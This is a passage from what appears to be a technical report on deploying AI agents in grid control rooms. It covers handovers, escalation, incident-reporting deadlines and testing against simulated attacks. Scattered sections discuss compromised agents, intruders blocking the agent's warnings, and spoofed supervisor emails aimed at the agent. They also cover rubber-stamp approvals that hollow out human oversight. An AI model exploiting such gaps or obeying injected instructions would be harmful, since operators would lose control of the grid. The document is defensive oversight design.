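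| Changes since then | A shunt reactor connected at 14:06 |
| Unfinished actions | Transformer 2 connected at 14:09; transformer 1 still connected |
| Continuing effects | A battery discharging at 12 MW until 14:20; two readings that staff entered by hand |
| Open doubts | A line meter that disagrees with its neighbours; a breaker that opened for no known reason |
| Reason for the handover | Three failed checks of the agent's predictions |

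The state comes first because every later decision depends on it. The changes let the operator update it, and the unfinished actions show what needs immediate attention. Open doubts are easily lost in a handover, and an operator who receives a summary without them may trust a suspect meter again.

An agent that has crashed can't write this record, and nobody should trust one written by a compromised agent. Conventional software should keep the record current during normal operation, using the actual command log and breaker positions. The agent's own account is needed only for its doubts, and the record should label that account as unconfirmed. The agencies recommend giving the agent an identity in the logs that no person or other machine shares, which makes it possible to pick out its actions.

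A handover also needs a named operator to accept control. Until one does, conventional automation should hold the equipment in its prepared fallback mode. The agent's old approvals should lapse at the same time.

### Losing the skill to do without it

Fallback to manual control works only if operators can still do the job. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose manual skills they need when it fails. They give no measurements, so how quickly this happens in grid control rooms is an open question, but operators could get much less practice. In another illustrative example, an operator who once made 20 voltage adjustments a week and now makes one gets less practice in a year than they used to get in three weeks.

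The practice people still get may also be of the wrong kind. If the agent handles routine work, people take over mainly when the data are doubtful or the grid is under strain, so they have to do an unfamiliar task in the hardest conditions.

Staff numbers matter as much as skill. If CAISO's agents failed, five people would each have to work a full eight-hour shift every day on the outage review, which once took staff about 40 hours a day. Bypassing the agents would not restore that capacity if the company had moved those people to other jobs. Three months of isolation would be harder still, because the agents and many other automatic exchanges might be unavailable at the same time.

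The agencies advise training people to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as voltage readings, separate sensors or their own senses. A company could also schedule regular shifts without the agent, starting in quiet conditions, and time the work. If operators need 30 minutes for a task that must be done in ten, the company has to simplify the task, add staff or provide conventional automation.

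### Running generators when all communications fail

The most extreme fallback is for a power station that has lost every data and voice connection to the people who coordinate the grid. Its operators can still tell from the frequency whether to raise or lower output. Guttromson, Donnelly and Trudnowski (2018), in *Widespread Loss of Communications in Grid Systems*, reproduce a one-page guide for generators in western North America that uses this fact:

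- In the green band around 60 Hz, let the governor control the output.
- In the yellow zone, raise output if frequency is low or lower it if frequency is high, in small steps to avoid overcorrecting.
- In the red zone, do the same as quickly as possible.

Staff can follow these instructions without knowing why communications failed, but the guide applies only when all communications have failed. An operator who lost just one data link and began adjusting output independently could work against automatic generation control, which would still be correcting the same deviation.

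If generators can't meet demand, relays at substations disconnect up to 25% of it as a last resort. This load shedding typically starts at 59.1 Hz and continues down to 58.3 Hz. The relays need no communications, but they can't keep a hospital connected while disconnecting less critical customers on the same circuit.

Frequency shows whether total generation matches demand, but not where the power is flowing. Suppose demand in a city rises by 200 MW and the day's schedule assigns the increase to a nearby plant, but a distant plant reacts first. Frequency recovers, so nothing triggers the nearby plant to raise its output, and the extra power crosses a long line that the schedule was designed to avoid loading. Guttromson and colleagues call the accumulation of such departures from the schedule "dispatch drift".

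The researchers simulated it on a simplified model of the western grid. In 1,000 trials, they randomly raised or lowered each generator's output by up to 15% while keeping total generation and demand in balance. In some trials, the flow between Oregon and California more than doubled. Real relays would probably have tripped lines before the flow rose that far, risking cascading failures. About 13% of the trials produced no power-flow solution, which the researchers took as a sign of strained voltages rather than proof of collapse. They present the results as an outer bound on what could happen and consider a complete loss of communications extremely unlikely.

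A second simulation shows another hidden dependence, this time on communications. Some automatic schemes protect long lines by disconnecting distant generators within moments of a disturbance, which allows the lines to carry more power in normal times. When the simulation removed 1,400 MW of generation in Arizona, such a scheme disconnected 1,000 MW in the north-west and kept the flow into California within its limit. The scheme could not act without communications. Operators who knew this would normally cut the flow by 300 to 400 MW beforehand, but they would need communications to arrange the cut.

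Guttromson and colleagues therefore recommend preparing while communication links still work. Control centres would continuously produce emergency schedules and send them to generators, which would use them if contact failed. Companies would also staff major substations and restore telephone or radio contact with power stations first. An agent could help by drafting updated schedules every hour for conventional software to check against line limits. Power stations would then have a recent plan to follow even if both the agent and the communication links failed.

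## Calling in human operators and security staff

An agent with narrow authority will regularly face decisions that a person must make. It then needs to alert the right people to the anomaly while they can still act, and tell them enough to do so. US grid companies must also notify outside bodies, in some cases within an hour, and that deadline can pass before anyone knows the cause.

### Who hears first

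NERC's *Cyber Intrusion Guide* covers what an operator should do when staff have investigated strange behaviour and couldn't resolve it. The operator takes any immediate steps in the company's incident response plan, contacts the cybersecurity team as soon as possible and follows its instructions. Version 2, from March 2023, appears to be the latest, although NERC reviews its guidelines every three years and this one was due for review in March 2026. Taken together, the guide's lists give this sequence:

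1. Technical support for the EMS, OT and office computers, along with the cybersecurity team
2. The other operators on duty
3. Field crews working in or around equipment that may be involved
4. Neighbouring control centres, by telephone or through the Reliability Coordinator Information System, a shared message service

NERC lists these as bullet points and doesn't rank the first three. The firmest part of the order is that a company notifies its own people before anyone outside it. The company should notify field crews first, without waiting for the support desk to finish its checks, whenever someone may be next to equipment that could operate unexpectedly.

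In PJM's region, a member company's operator who observes sabotage also contacts PJM's shift supervisor. PJM can then reach all its members at once through the All-Call system.

An agent can alert staff inside the company faster than an operator can. An operator who makes four two-minute calls needs eight minutes to tell everyone, while an agent can message all four people at once. The agent should only draft messages that go outside the company, and a person should send them. A neighbouring control room may change its own power flows if it hears of a possible attack, and a mistaken warning is hard to take back.

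### Operators run the grid and security staff deal with the intruder

The guide says that system operators "are not responders for Cyber Security Incidents". Their job is to keep the grid reliable, assess how the incident could affect it, and describe what they have seen. The responders identify, contain and remove the intrusion, and restore the affected systems. NERC wants each group to know enough about the other's work to ask questions early, without turning operators into security specialists.

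The two jobs can conflict when responders and operators need the same equipment. Suppose the police ask a company to leave a substation computer exactly as it is so that they can copy its memory, but the operators need to restart it to regain control of six breakers. NERC asks for a coordinated response that preserves evidence while keeping the grid reliable, but it doesn't say who decides when those goals conflict. The company's plan should name that person. An agent can help by listing what the operators would lose under each choice, including which of the six breakers they may need in the next hour.

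The same boundary should apply to the agent. It can pass on logs and readings, but it shouldn't probe a suspect computer unless the security team asks it to, because probing could destroy evidence or alert an intruder.

### When the agent should call someone

An agent should escalate in four situations. Escalating means passing a decision or a warning to someone with the authority to act on it. The examples are illustrative.

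| Situation | Example | What the agent asks for |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence conflicts | Two frequency meters at one site differ by 0.2 Hz | A reading from a third instrument |
| The action is beyond its authority | Relieving an overload would mean opening a transmission line | The operator's decision, with a study attached |
| Nobody could undo the step | Restarting a remote terminal unit would erase its event records | The security team's agreement before anyone restarts it |
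| It can't meet the deadline | A full study takes six minutes, but the line can carry its overload for only five | An immediate decision, based on what the agent already has |

The agent should not use up the operator's time on its own analysis. In the earlier example, a line can carry an overload for 15 minutes, the operator needs four minutes to decide, and the switching takes one, so someone must answer the agent's call within ten minutes. If the agent waits two minutes for a reply before trying the next person, and the first two don't answer, it must have made the first call by minute six, and even that leaves no margin. It makes more sense to call at once and send the finished study afterwards.

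The agent doesn't need to call staff about every conflict between readings. If one meter disagrees with three others and nothing depends on it in the next hour, a maintenance ticket is enough. The agent should call if somebody is about to make a decision based on that meter.

### Two messages about one breaker

Suppose two parallel lines, A and B, leave Eastfield substation. At 14:12 a breaker opens and disconnects line A. Line B picks up the extra power and now carries 540 MW. It can stay above 500 MW for only 30 minutes. (The substation and all the figures are illustrative.)

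A poor message would read: "CRITICAL: probable cyberattack at Eastfield. Anomalous breaker activity, confidence 94%. Isolate immediately."

It leaves out line B, the only part of the problem with a known deadline. It also names a cause that nobody has established, and the reader can't tell whether the 94% refers to an attack or just to something unusual. An operator who took "isolate" to mean opening breakers rather than cutting communications would also put line B out of service.

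A better message puts the decision first:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Move 80 MW of generation from the western plant to the eastern plant. Do not reclose line A yet. |
| Time left | Decide by 14:30. The move takes 10 minutes, and line B must be below 500 MW by 14:42. |
| Observations | Line A's breaker opened at 14:12. The available logs show no command and no relay trip. Line B carries 540 MW, and the meters at both ends agree. |
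| Possible causes | Unknown. A relay that failed to report its trip, a software error or an unauthorised command would all fit. |
| Actions taken | Power-flow study run; it predicts 480 MW on line B after the move. Logs sent to the security desk at 14:13. Nothing switched. |
| Still open | A crew is scheduled at Eastfield until 16:00. Nobody has reached it. |

The operator can approve the generation move without knowing the cause, since line B is overloaded either way. The cause matters more for line A, because reclosing it could feed a real short circuit, endanger the crew or give an intruder another breaker to open. The agent therefore advises against reclosing until someone has checked the cause.

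The security desk needs a different version, with the breaker's identity, the exact times, the accounts that were logged in and a list of missing logs. It has little use for the generation move. A single message with enough detail for the investigator would be too long for the operator. The desk's version should still mention line B and its deadline. NERC asks operators to describe the observed and potential effects on the grid when they call security, because this helps responders set priorities.

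Neither version gives a probability of an attack, because the logs are incomplete.

### Alarm floods and silence

A large disturbance can set off hundreds of alarms within minutes. At ten seconds per alarm, for example, an operator would need 50 minutes to read 300 of them. An agent can group the alarms, for instance by reporting that 290 of them follow from the loss of one busbar, the conductor that a substation's lines connect to.

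Grouping alarms is risky when a fault might be an attack, because the important alarm may be the one that doesn't fit the group. If a login from an unfamiliar account arrives among 290 voltage alarms from the same substation, a program that groups by location will hide it. The agent should list alarms that don't fit separately, and the operator should always be able to open the full list. Conventional software should do the basic sorting in case the agent fails.

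An absence of alarms can mislead people too, as it did at FirstEnergy in 2003. The agent's display should show the time of its last complete check and the age of its oldest essential reading, and a separate program should raise an alarm if either stops updating. Otherwise, an operator can't tell whether there are no alarms because the grid is normal or because the agent has stopped working.

### Repeated false alarms

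In an illustrative case, a company has 5,000 anomalies a year, of which 1 in 1,000 is an attack, and uses the detector described earlier, which wrongly flags 2% of faults. The detector raises about two flags a week, or 105 a year, and about five of those 105 are attacks. There is about a 40% chance that 20 flags in a row are all false, in which case operators would go ten weeks without a correct flag and could easily conclude that the detector was broken.

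Making each flag easier to handle is a better first step than raising the detector's threshold, which would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks. A security analyst can easily read two tickets a week in working hours, but a shift supervisor who is called twice a week at three in the morning will soon stop answering. The agent should phone someone only when the flag has a deadline, is supported by a second independent source, or involves a threat to people on site.

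Operators should also hear how each case ended, because they are less likely to keep reporting anomalies if they send reports to another department and hear nothing back. An operator can read "The relay had tripped, but its reporting link was down" in five seconds and know what to check next time.

### Approval that has become automatic

An operator who approves everything provides no check on the agent, even though the records show a human decision each time. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals and 10 are wrong. An attentive operator might catch nine of the wrong ones, while an operator who has stopped reading closely might catch only two and let eight through. Improving the agent may not solve this, because rarer errors give operators less reason to stay suspicious. Even at this error rate, an operator who reviews 20 proposals a shift would see a wrong one only about every fifth shift.

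The most direct remedy is for the agent to ask for fewer approvals and save the operator's attention for steps such as moving 80 MW between plants. For those steps, the screen should show the strongest evidence against the proposal next to the approve button. The operator could also have to enter a reading from a display that the agent doesn't control, such as the flow on line B. This takes a few seconds and makes the operator check at least one independent source.

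Approval times are worth recording, because operators who regularly approve a hundred-word message within three seconds aren't reading it. The supervisor should treat this first as a sign that the agent asks for approval too often, since disciplining the operators would mostly teach them to wait longer before approving.

There is little public evidence on how grid operators perform with AI assistants. The vendor's figures for CAISO's agents don't show how often staff catch a wrong recommendation, or whether staff would have decided better without a recommendation.

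A controlled study would give the same simulated anomalies to operators with and without an assistant, and the assistant's advice would sometimes be wrong. Suppose 90% of unaided operators notice a false reading, but only 70% do when the assistant has accepted it. With one case per person, researchers would need about 62 operators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is probably more than one control room can spare, so several companies would have to take part. Giving each operator several cases would reduce the number needed, though one person's answers aren't fully independent of each other.

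### When nobody answers

The agent should treat an unanswered request as a refusal. If it could treat silence as consent, it would gain authority when the control room was busiest, and an intruder could get approval by blocking the messages.

The company should therefore write down whom the agent calls next and how long it waits. An illustrative list for the Eastfield message might be:

| Time | Step |
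|---|---|
| 14:14 | Message to the operator's screen, with a sound |
| 14:16 | Call to the same operator's desk telephone |
| 14:18 | Call to the shift supervisor |
| 14:21 | Call to the backup control centre |
| 14:30 | The agent reports that the deadline for a decision has passed, switches nothing and keeps calling |

The last row is uncomfortable because line B will stay overloaded and its protection may disconnect it. If engineers consider that outcome unacceptable, they can approve an automatic generation reduction in advance and let conventional software carry it out. The agent shouldn't devise its own reduction at 14:30.

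The agent should treat an alert as acknowledged only when a named person replies, since the message may have appeared on a screen nobody was watching. That person should also be able to reply "seen, but I can't deal with it", so the agent can move down the list without waiting.

When a cyber event disables its internet or its main control systems, PJM puts additional dispatchers on shift to help with communication. The same precaution makes sense for a company with an agent, because the agent will produce more messages when the operators have the least time to read them.

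### When the channel may be compromised

An intruder in the control network may be able to read, change or block the agent's messages. If the agent's warning about Eastfield travels through the same computers it is warning about, the operator may never see it. Important warnings need a second route that avoids those computers, such as a telephone system on separate equipment.

Backup communication routes need regular checks. Under an elevated terrorism alert, or when a neighbouring grid operator reports suspicious activity, PJM may choose to test its satellite phones daily at first and then weekly. If all of PJM's telecommunications fail, power station owners try to reach it through their local transmission company, and transmission companies try through power stations or neighbouring transmission companies. People relaying a message can garble it, so a short message with the numbers written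 out is safer than a long explanation.

The same PJM list of possible actions also covers verifying callers. An operator who does not recognise another operator should call that operator's organisation back, or organisations should have a password to validate instructions. PJM lists these measures for periods of heightened threat, not as a standing rule.

Calling back works because an impostor would need to control the organisation's telephone line, which is much harder than sounding convincing. The operator must take the number from a trusted list, not from the caller. PJM's wording applies only when the operator doesn't recognise the other person, which is a weakness because software can now imitate a familiar voice. A company would do better to require a call back for any unexpected instruction to switch equipment, whoever seems to be speaking. This takes a minute or two, so the company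 should decide beforehand which emergencies leave no time for it.

People may also try to deceive the agent. NERC warns that operators can be targets of social engineering, in which someone tricks them into giving away information or access. The agent should give an email that appears to come from the shift supervisor no more authority than any other text. It should accept approvals only through the system the company built for them, and should accept none if that system is under suspicion.

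A message to everyone that lists the intruder accounts the security team has found may also reach the intruder. NERC notes that security staff may take over confidential communications about an incident, and that operators may need legal advice on what they can release. The agent can send operators the facts they need to run the grid and share investigative details only on the security team's own channel.

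### Reports to outside bodies

In the United States, three overlapping sets of reporting rules mattered in late 2026. The Department of Energy (DOE) requires Form DOE-417. NERC's mandatory standard CIP-008-6 covers cyber incidents, and another, EOP-004-4, covers disturbances and damage to the grid. The table combines the deadlines from the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE-417 Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*, ReliabilityFirst's *Incident Response and Incident Management* (2020) and ReliabilityFirst's *Event Analysis & Reporting*. It lists only some of the events each rule covers.

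| Rule | Examples of what companies must report | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| DOE-417, emergency alert | A reportable cyber incident; any other cyber event that interrupts operations; an uncontrolled loss of 300 MW of customer demand for 15 minutes | Within 1 hour of the incident |
| DOE-417, normal report | A cyber event that could affect reliability; 50,000 customers without power for an hour | Within 6 hours |
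| DOE-417, attempted compromise | An attempt to break into an important control system | End of the next calendar day after the company determines it was an attempt |
| DOE-417, system report | Three or more transmission facilities lost unexpectedly to one disturbance; a control centre without monitoring or control for 30 minutes | 24 hours after recognition or the end of the next business day, whichever is later |
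| CIP-008-6 | A reportable cyber incident | 1 hour |
| CIP-008-6 | An attempt to compromise a covered system | End of the next calendar day |
| EOP-004-4 | Many of the same events as the DOE system report | 24 hours or the end of the next business day, whichever is later |

DOE also wants a final report within 72 hours unless the company has provided an interim update, and CIP-008-6 requires updates within seven days of new information. Reports under CIP-008-6 go to CISA and to the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which NERC operates. *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure* (Ball, 2025) says that E-ISAC keeps watch around the clock, shares information with more than 1,900 organisations and is separate from NERC's enforcement work. That separation should make companies less reluctant to report something they aren't sure about.

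One form, the DOE-417, can meet several of these duties. If the company ticks the right boxes on the form, U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) staff forward it to NERC, E-ISAC and CISA. This satisfies CIP-008 for cyber incidents and attempts, and EOP-004 for most of the physical events. But DOE does not guarantee that the forwarded emails arrive, so someone should confirm that they did.

DOE estimates that the whole form takes 1.8 hours on average, longer than the shortest deadline. In the first hour, a company needs to submit only the opening part, which takes about ten minutes, plus contact details and, for a reportable cyber incident, a few facts about the attack. During a critical event, it may telephone DOE first and submit the form later. Its computer or physical security department can also file some reports directly, so the operators don't have to. For reports that PJM must pass on under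 EOP-004, its members must also send PJM a copy within 18 hours, six hours before the 24-hour limit.

Both NERC standards have successors on the way. FERC (2026) approved CIP-008-7.1 in March, and it becomes mandatory on 1 July 2028, the start of the first calendar quarter at least 24 months after the order took effect on 26 May 2026. Companies may adopt it earlier. EOP-004-5 would add a duty to report sudden losses of generation from solar, wind and battery plants. IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026), from Ontario's grid operator, records that NERC's board adopted EOP-004-5 in June and that NERC asked for approval in July, so companies should check its status before relying on the older version.

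The American Public Power Association's *Grid Security Issue Brief* explains that CIRCIA, a 2022 US law, will also require reports of cyber incidents within 72 hours and of ransom payments within 24 hours. A company should check whether CISA's detailed rules are in force before it sets its agent's reminders.

### What to report when an attack is only a suspicion

Many of these duties depend on what happened to the grid, regardless of the cause. If the Eastfield trouble spread and 300 MW of customers lost power for 15 minutes, the company would owe DOE a report within the hour, even if everyone believed a squirrel had caused it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Form DOE-417 Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report* lets the company mark the cause as "Unknown" and correct it later. The federal rule behind the form, published in the eCFR, calls for the initiating events "to the extent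 known or reasonably suspected", so a company can't withhold a well-founded suspicion just because it lacks proof.

A suspected attack can also trigger a report. The form covers damage to a facility from "actual or suspected intentional human action". *Cyber Security Incidents*, from Texas RE, the body that oversees grid reliability in most of Texas, gives the definition of a cyber incident used in NERC's standards. That definition includes a "suspicious event" as well as a malicious act, but the event must also compromise or disrupt a protected system, or attempt to, so an odd reading alone doesn't qualify.

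At Eastfield, one breaker has opened, no customer has lost power and the logs are incomplete. The company probably doesn't have to report this immediately. If investigators then find that someone opened the breaker through the control system without permission, the company will have to decide whether this is a reportable cyber incident, and it very likely is.

The two one-hour clocks can then start at different times. Under NERC's *CIP-008-7*, which keeps the current deadlines, the hour starts when the company determines that an incident is reportable, while under DOE's instructions it starts when the incident occurs. If the breaker opened at 14:12 and the company made that determination at 17:00, the notice to E-ISAC and CISA is due by 18:00, but DOE's deadline, read literally, is 15:12, almost two hours before the company made that determination. The company's lawyers should decide in advance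 how to handle that case. Meanwhile, an agent can log when each fact became known and start a provisional countdown at 14:12.

A deadline that starts when a company makes a determination gives the company some incentive to delay making one. NERC requires each company to have a written process for classifying incidents and its own criteria for what counts as an attempt. Those criteria should include a time limit, such as requiring a named security manager to decide within two hours of the agent's first warning, even if only to say that the evidence is still insufficient.

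This process produces very few reports. NERC received only one qualifying report under CIP-008-6 in 2025, the fewest on record, according to RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026). NERC's *2024 CIP-008-6 Annual Report* notes that the standard has required companies to report attempted as well as successful compromises since January 2021. The low number is a poor base rate for an agent to use, because it could mean that companies keep intruders out of their important systems, that they classify most suspicious events as less than an attempted compromise, or that they fail to recognise some.

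An agent can draft these reports but shouldn't submit them. Classifying an incident is a legal decision, late reports can bring civil penalties of up to $12,531 a day, and knowingly making a false statement on the DOE form is a crime. Language models can hallucinate, so the person who signs should check in particular that the agent has left the cause as "Unknown" if nobody has established it.

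## Testing how the agent behaves when the cause is ambiguous

Confirmed attacks are rare and a bad decision can black out a city, so a company has to test how its agent handles ambiguous anomalies before a real attack happens. The test cases should have causes that the testers know but the agent doesn't. Several public tests cover parts of this problem, but none appears to require an agent to act on doubtful readings before a deadline without knowing whether it faces a fault or an attack.

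### From simulator to control room

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to start testing on infrastructure designed for it. As the system matures, operators can use more realistic equipment that is still outside production, including real hardware. They should try the system in production only after "sufficient testing" on that equipment. The agencies don't say how much is sufficient, and each stage leaves different questions unanswered.

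| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Behaviour in thousands of cases, including blackouts | Quirks of real devices that nobody put in the model |
| Realistic non-production system with real hardware | Delays, data formats and the way a real device reports a lost value | How often each kind of anomaly occurs in service |
| Limited production | False alarms on the company's own mix of anomalies | The response to attacks, since few or none will occur |

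The agencies recommend rough simulations early on because engineers can repeat them quickly. For example, if one simulated incident takes a minute, 20 computers can run 28,800 in a day, so engineers can change a threshold and soon see its effect on thousands of cases. But these simulations only test the agent on problems that somebody modelled. Suppose the simulator leaves a gap in the data when a communications link fails, while the company's real terminal units keep repeating the last value. An agent that handles the gaps perfectly may still fail to detect the repeated values.

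Testing with real hardware exposes this kind of mistake. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect a relay or terminal unit to a simulated grid, so the device receives realistic signals and the simulator responds to what the device does. Virtual controllers are quicker to set up, and the agencies suggest them where physical effects don't matter. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes STAISYS, a project that places AI in emulated energy systems and simulates attacks on them, partly to judge whether the AI is ready for operational use.

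Recordings from the company's own grid would make either stage more realistic. But the agencies warn against exposing production data in test systems, so the company would have to protect the copies as carefully as the originals.

A cautious first step in production is to give the agent live data but send its recommendations to a log that operators don't see. The illustrative company from the previous section has 5,000 anomalies a year, of which 1 in 1,000 is an attack. In three months the agent would see about 1,250 anomalies, with a 29% chance that none was an attack. If it wrongly flagged 25 faults, its true false-alarm rate would probably be between 1.3% and 2.9%, which is precise enough to plan staffing. The trial would provide almost no information about how often the agent misses attacks, so that rate has to come from simulation, with the weaknesses already described for classifier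 scores.

### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose a test contains 10,000 anomalies, ten of which are attacks. One program labels every anomaly a fault, while another tries to find the attacks.

| | Always answers "fault" | Flags suspicious cases |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Faults wrongly flagged | 0 of 9,990 | 100 of 9,990 |
| Correct answers | 9,990 | 9,899 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.0% |

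The useless program has the higher accuracy because faults make up nearly the whole test.

Published results show a milder version of this. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compared a language model with conventional classifiers on the same data. On one dataset, the conventional classifiers were about 97% accurate but missed about one in eight critical cases. The language model was only slightly more accurate, at about 98%, but missed about one critical case in 27.

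Tests should also count false alarms separately. In *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026), a conventional detector wrongly flagged 273 normal stretches of data, about 19.5% of them. At one stretch a minute, that rate would produce about 280 false alarms a day. Two detectors that used language models raised none, partly because fixed rules decided when to consult the model and discarded physically implausible reports. But the test contained only four periods of attack, so even a detector that caught all four could still miss up to about half of all attacks, at 95% confidence.

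A company therefore needs several measures, and each of them has a weakness.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks | Share of attacks the agent never flags | The test attacks may be unusually easy |
| False alarms | Share of faults it flags, and the number per week | A small share can still mean many calls |
| Delay | Time from the first abnormal reading to the warning | An average leaves out attacks it never caught |
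| Calibration | Whether a tenth of the cases it rates at 10% are attacks | Quoting the base rate every time is calibrated but useless |
| Needless escalations | Calls that changed no decision | Some of these calls ruled out a real danger |
| Missing escalations | Cases where a person had to decide and heard nothing in time | Experts may disagree about which cases these are |
| Customers disconnected | Customers multiplied by hours without power | Disconnecting some customers can save the rest |
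| Time to a safe state | Time until the grid can again survive its worst single loss | An agent could get there quickly by cutting customers off |

For that reason, the last two measures should be considered together. They should also be compared with what the existing relays and operators would have done, since some incidents disconnect customers regardless of the response.

Calibration takes more cases than people tend to expect. Suppose an agent rates 100 anomalies at a 5% chance of attack. If it is right, about five will be attacks, and there is only about a 4% chance of finding one or none. With ten such anomalies, the most likely result is no attacks at all, whether the true chance is 5% or 1%. (These are illustrative figures.)

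Testers usually include far more attacks than a control room would see, so that they have enough to count. An agent that assumes the usual base rate will therefore seem too slow to suspect an attack. The testers should either tell the agent the share of attacks beforehand or correct its estimates for that share afterwards. They should also check performance at the company's own base rate, because CISA and its partners want owners to know how a system's false positives compare with the rate of true positives.

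A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a good action. *OperAItor* (2026), which concerns chemical plants, warns that an agent may diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend a step that brings on a protective shutdown sooner. Conversely, at the Eastfield substation in the previous section, moving 80 MW of generation relieves the overloaded line even if the agent is wrong about why the breaker opened. Scoring the diagnosis and the action separately can catch both cases, and the action matters more in the first few minutes.

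### Competitions against an opponent that disconnects lines

RTE's competitions have produced the largest public record of software running a simulated grid while an opponent disrupts it. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition, which attracted more than 300 participants. In its robustness track, agents ran part of a standard 118-bus test grid for 24 separate simulated weeks. An opponent disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. The agent could rearrange substations, switch lines or change generation, and it could simulate an action before taking it. A week ended early if any customers lost power.

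The organisers scored each week on this scale and averaged the results:

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Immediate blackout | −100 |
| Survived as long as an agent that did nothing | 0 |
| Completed the week | 80 |
| Completed it and cut operating costs by a further 20% | 100 |

A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won with a score of 59.26, ahead of Huawei's 46.89. RTE's rule-based program scored about 25. A team that used a simple expert system came fifth with 41.38, so it was possible to do well without machine learning. All of the top ten teams simulated their actions before taking them instead of relying on a learned policy alone. There were nine weeks out of the 24 that no agent completed, nearly all of them in winter, when demand was high.

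The organisers kept the final test weeks secret. One team lost ten points between the practice leaderboard and the final test because it had tuned its agent too closely to the practice cases. A grid company that tests an agent repeatedly on the same 50 incidents risks the same mistake, so it should reserve some of them for a final test.

Training against an opponent may also have helped the agents. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) compared agents from this competition with one from an earlier competition that had no opponent. The agents trained against the opponent did better both with and without one, while the earlier agent's score fell sharply once the opponent began disconnecting lines. The agents also differed in design, so the opponent may not account for the whole difference in performance.

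These results are weak evidence about how an agent would handle doubtful data. The agents could see the complete state of the grid at every step, and the opponent could disconnect a line but never falsify a reading. An agent that ranked first in 2020 might still fail if alarms stopped working, as FirstEnergy's did.

An agent can also earn a high average score over 24 weeks and still take a catastrophic action in one of them. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) points out that standard reinforcement learning maximises expected reward and gives no hard guarantee against such actions, especially in rare disturbances.

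### Scoring the agent on its warnings

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 competition by RTE and its partners in which the agent also had to warn an imaginary operator when it was likely to fail. Because the operator's attention was limited, each alarm used one point of an attention budget. The budget grew by 1.5 points a day and could never exceed three, so an agent could send at most three alarms in a row.

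If the grid blacked out, an alarm counted only if the agent had sent it 10 to 60 minutes earlier. A later alarm would leave an operator no time to study the problem, and an earlier one would be too vague to be useful. The ideal lead time was 35 minutes. The agent also had to name which of three regions the trouble would start in.

| What happened during the week | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| No blackout | 100 |
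| Blackout, with an alarm 35 minutes before and the right region | 100 |
| The same, with the wrong region | 67 |
| Blackout, with an alarm close to 10 or 60 minutes before | Near 0 |
| Blackout without a valid alarm | −200 |

This made up 30% of the total score, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest. The opponent attacked about once a day, at random times, and each attack disconnected a line for two to eight hours.

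The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. Each had eight blackouts, and the winner gave valid warnings before five of them and the runner-up before four. That difference is too small to show which was better at foreseeing trouble. The winner also sent alarms before its other three blackouts, but only ten minutes ahead, which was too late to count. Such failures often came soon after the grid lost an important high-voltage line, when there was hardly any time to warn anyone.

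The winner used the operator's attention more sparingly. It sent 0.63 alarms a day versus the runner-up's 0.78, and lacked the attention budget for another alarm only 1.5% of the time, versus 10%. Some of the good timing was luck, because in two scenarios both agents happened to run out of budget after a well-timed alarm and would probably have sent another if they could. Marot and colleagues conclude that the agents weren't yet trustworthy enough.

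The organisers then tried a simple rule that sends an alarm if one line is out and another is overloaded. They combined it with an agent that never acted on the grid and with a capable one that simulated many actions.

| Rule for sending alarms | Valid warnings with the passive agent | Valid warnings with the capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| One line out and another overloaded | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
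| The same, plus a simulation of the next line loss | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The rule predicted failures better for the passive agent than for the more capable one. A passive agent fails for obvious reasons that a simple rule can detect. A capable agent handles the obvious problems, so the rule raises false alarms about them, and the agent's remaining failures are harder to predict. A company that improves its agent's control of the grid should therefore test its warnings again, because they may no longer predict the agent's failures well.

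### How many needless alerts one useful alert is worth

In the 2023 edition, agents had to say in advance which line losses they might not be able to handle. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives the default points for each case after the opponent disconnects a line:

| | Grid survives the next hour | Blackout within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Agent had sent an alert | −1 | +2 |
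| Agent had not sent an alert | +1 | −10 |

With these numbers, the agent should send an alert when the chance of a blackout after losing the line is above 1 in 7, or about 14%. If p is that chance, an alert earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, and staying silent earns (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p. The two are equal when 14p = 2, or p = 1/7. At that threshold, six out of seven alerts would be needless.

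A grid company may want a different balance. If it set the penalty for an unannounced blackout at −100 instead of −10, the threshold would fall to about 2%, and alerts at that level would be needless about 50 times out of 51. The penalties determine how often the agent interrupts the operator, so the control room's staff should help choose them.

The French company Artelys won the 2023 competition and published the results in *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024). Operating a grid well and anticipating failures are evidently separate skills, since Artelys' agent scored slightly lower than the runner-up at operating the grid (61.52 points against 61.93) but much higher at anticipating its own failures (61.13 against 48.97).

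A further test moved Artelys' agent from the simple simulator it had trained on to a more realistic one. Its score fell from 66.24 to 61.74, a drop of about 7%, and recovered to 63.29 after some retraining. That is encouraging, but the score left out the alerts, so it doesn't show whether the agent could still recognise its own limits on an unfamiliar grid. An operator would depend on that ability in an ambiguous incident.

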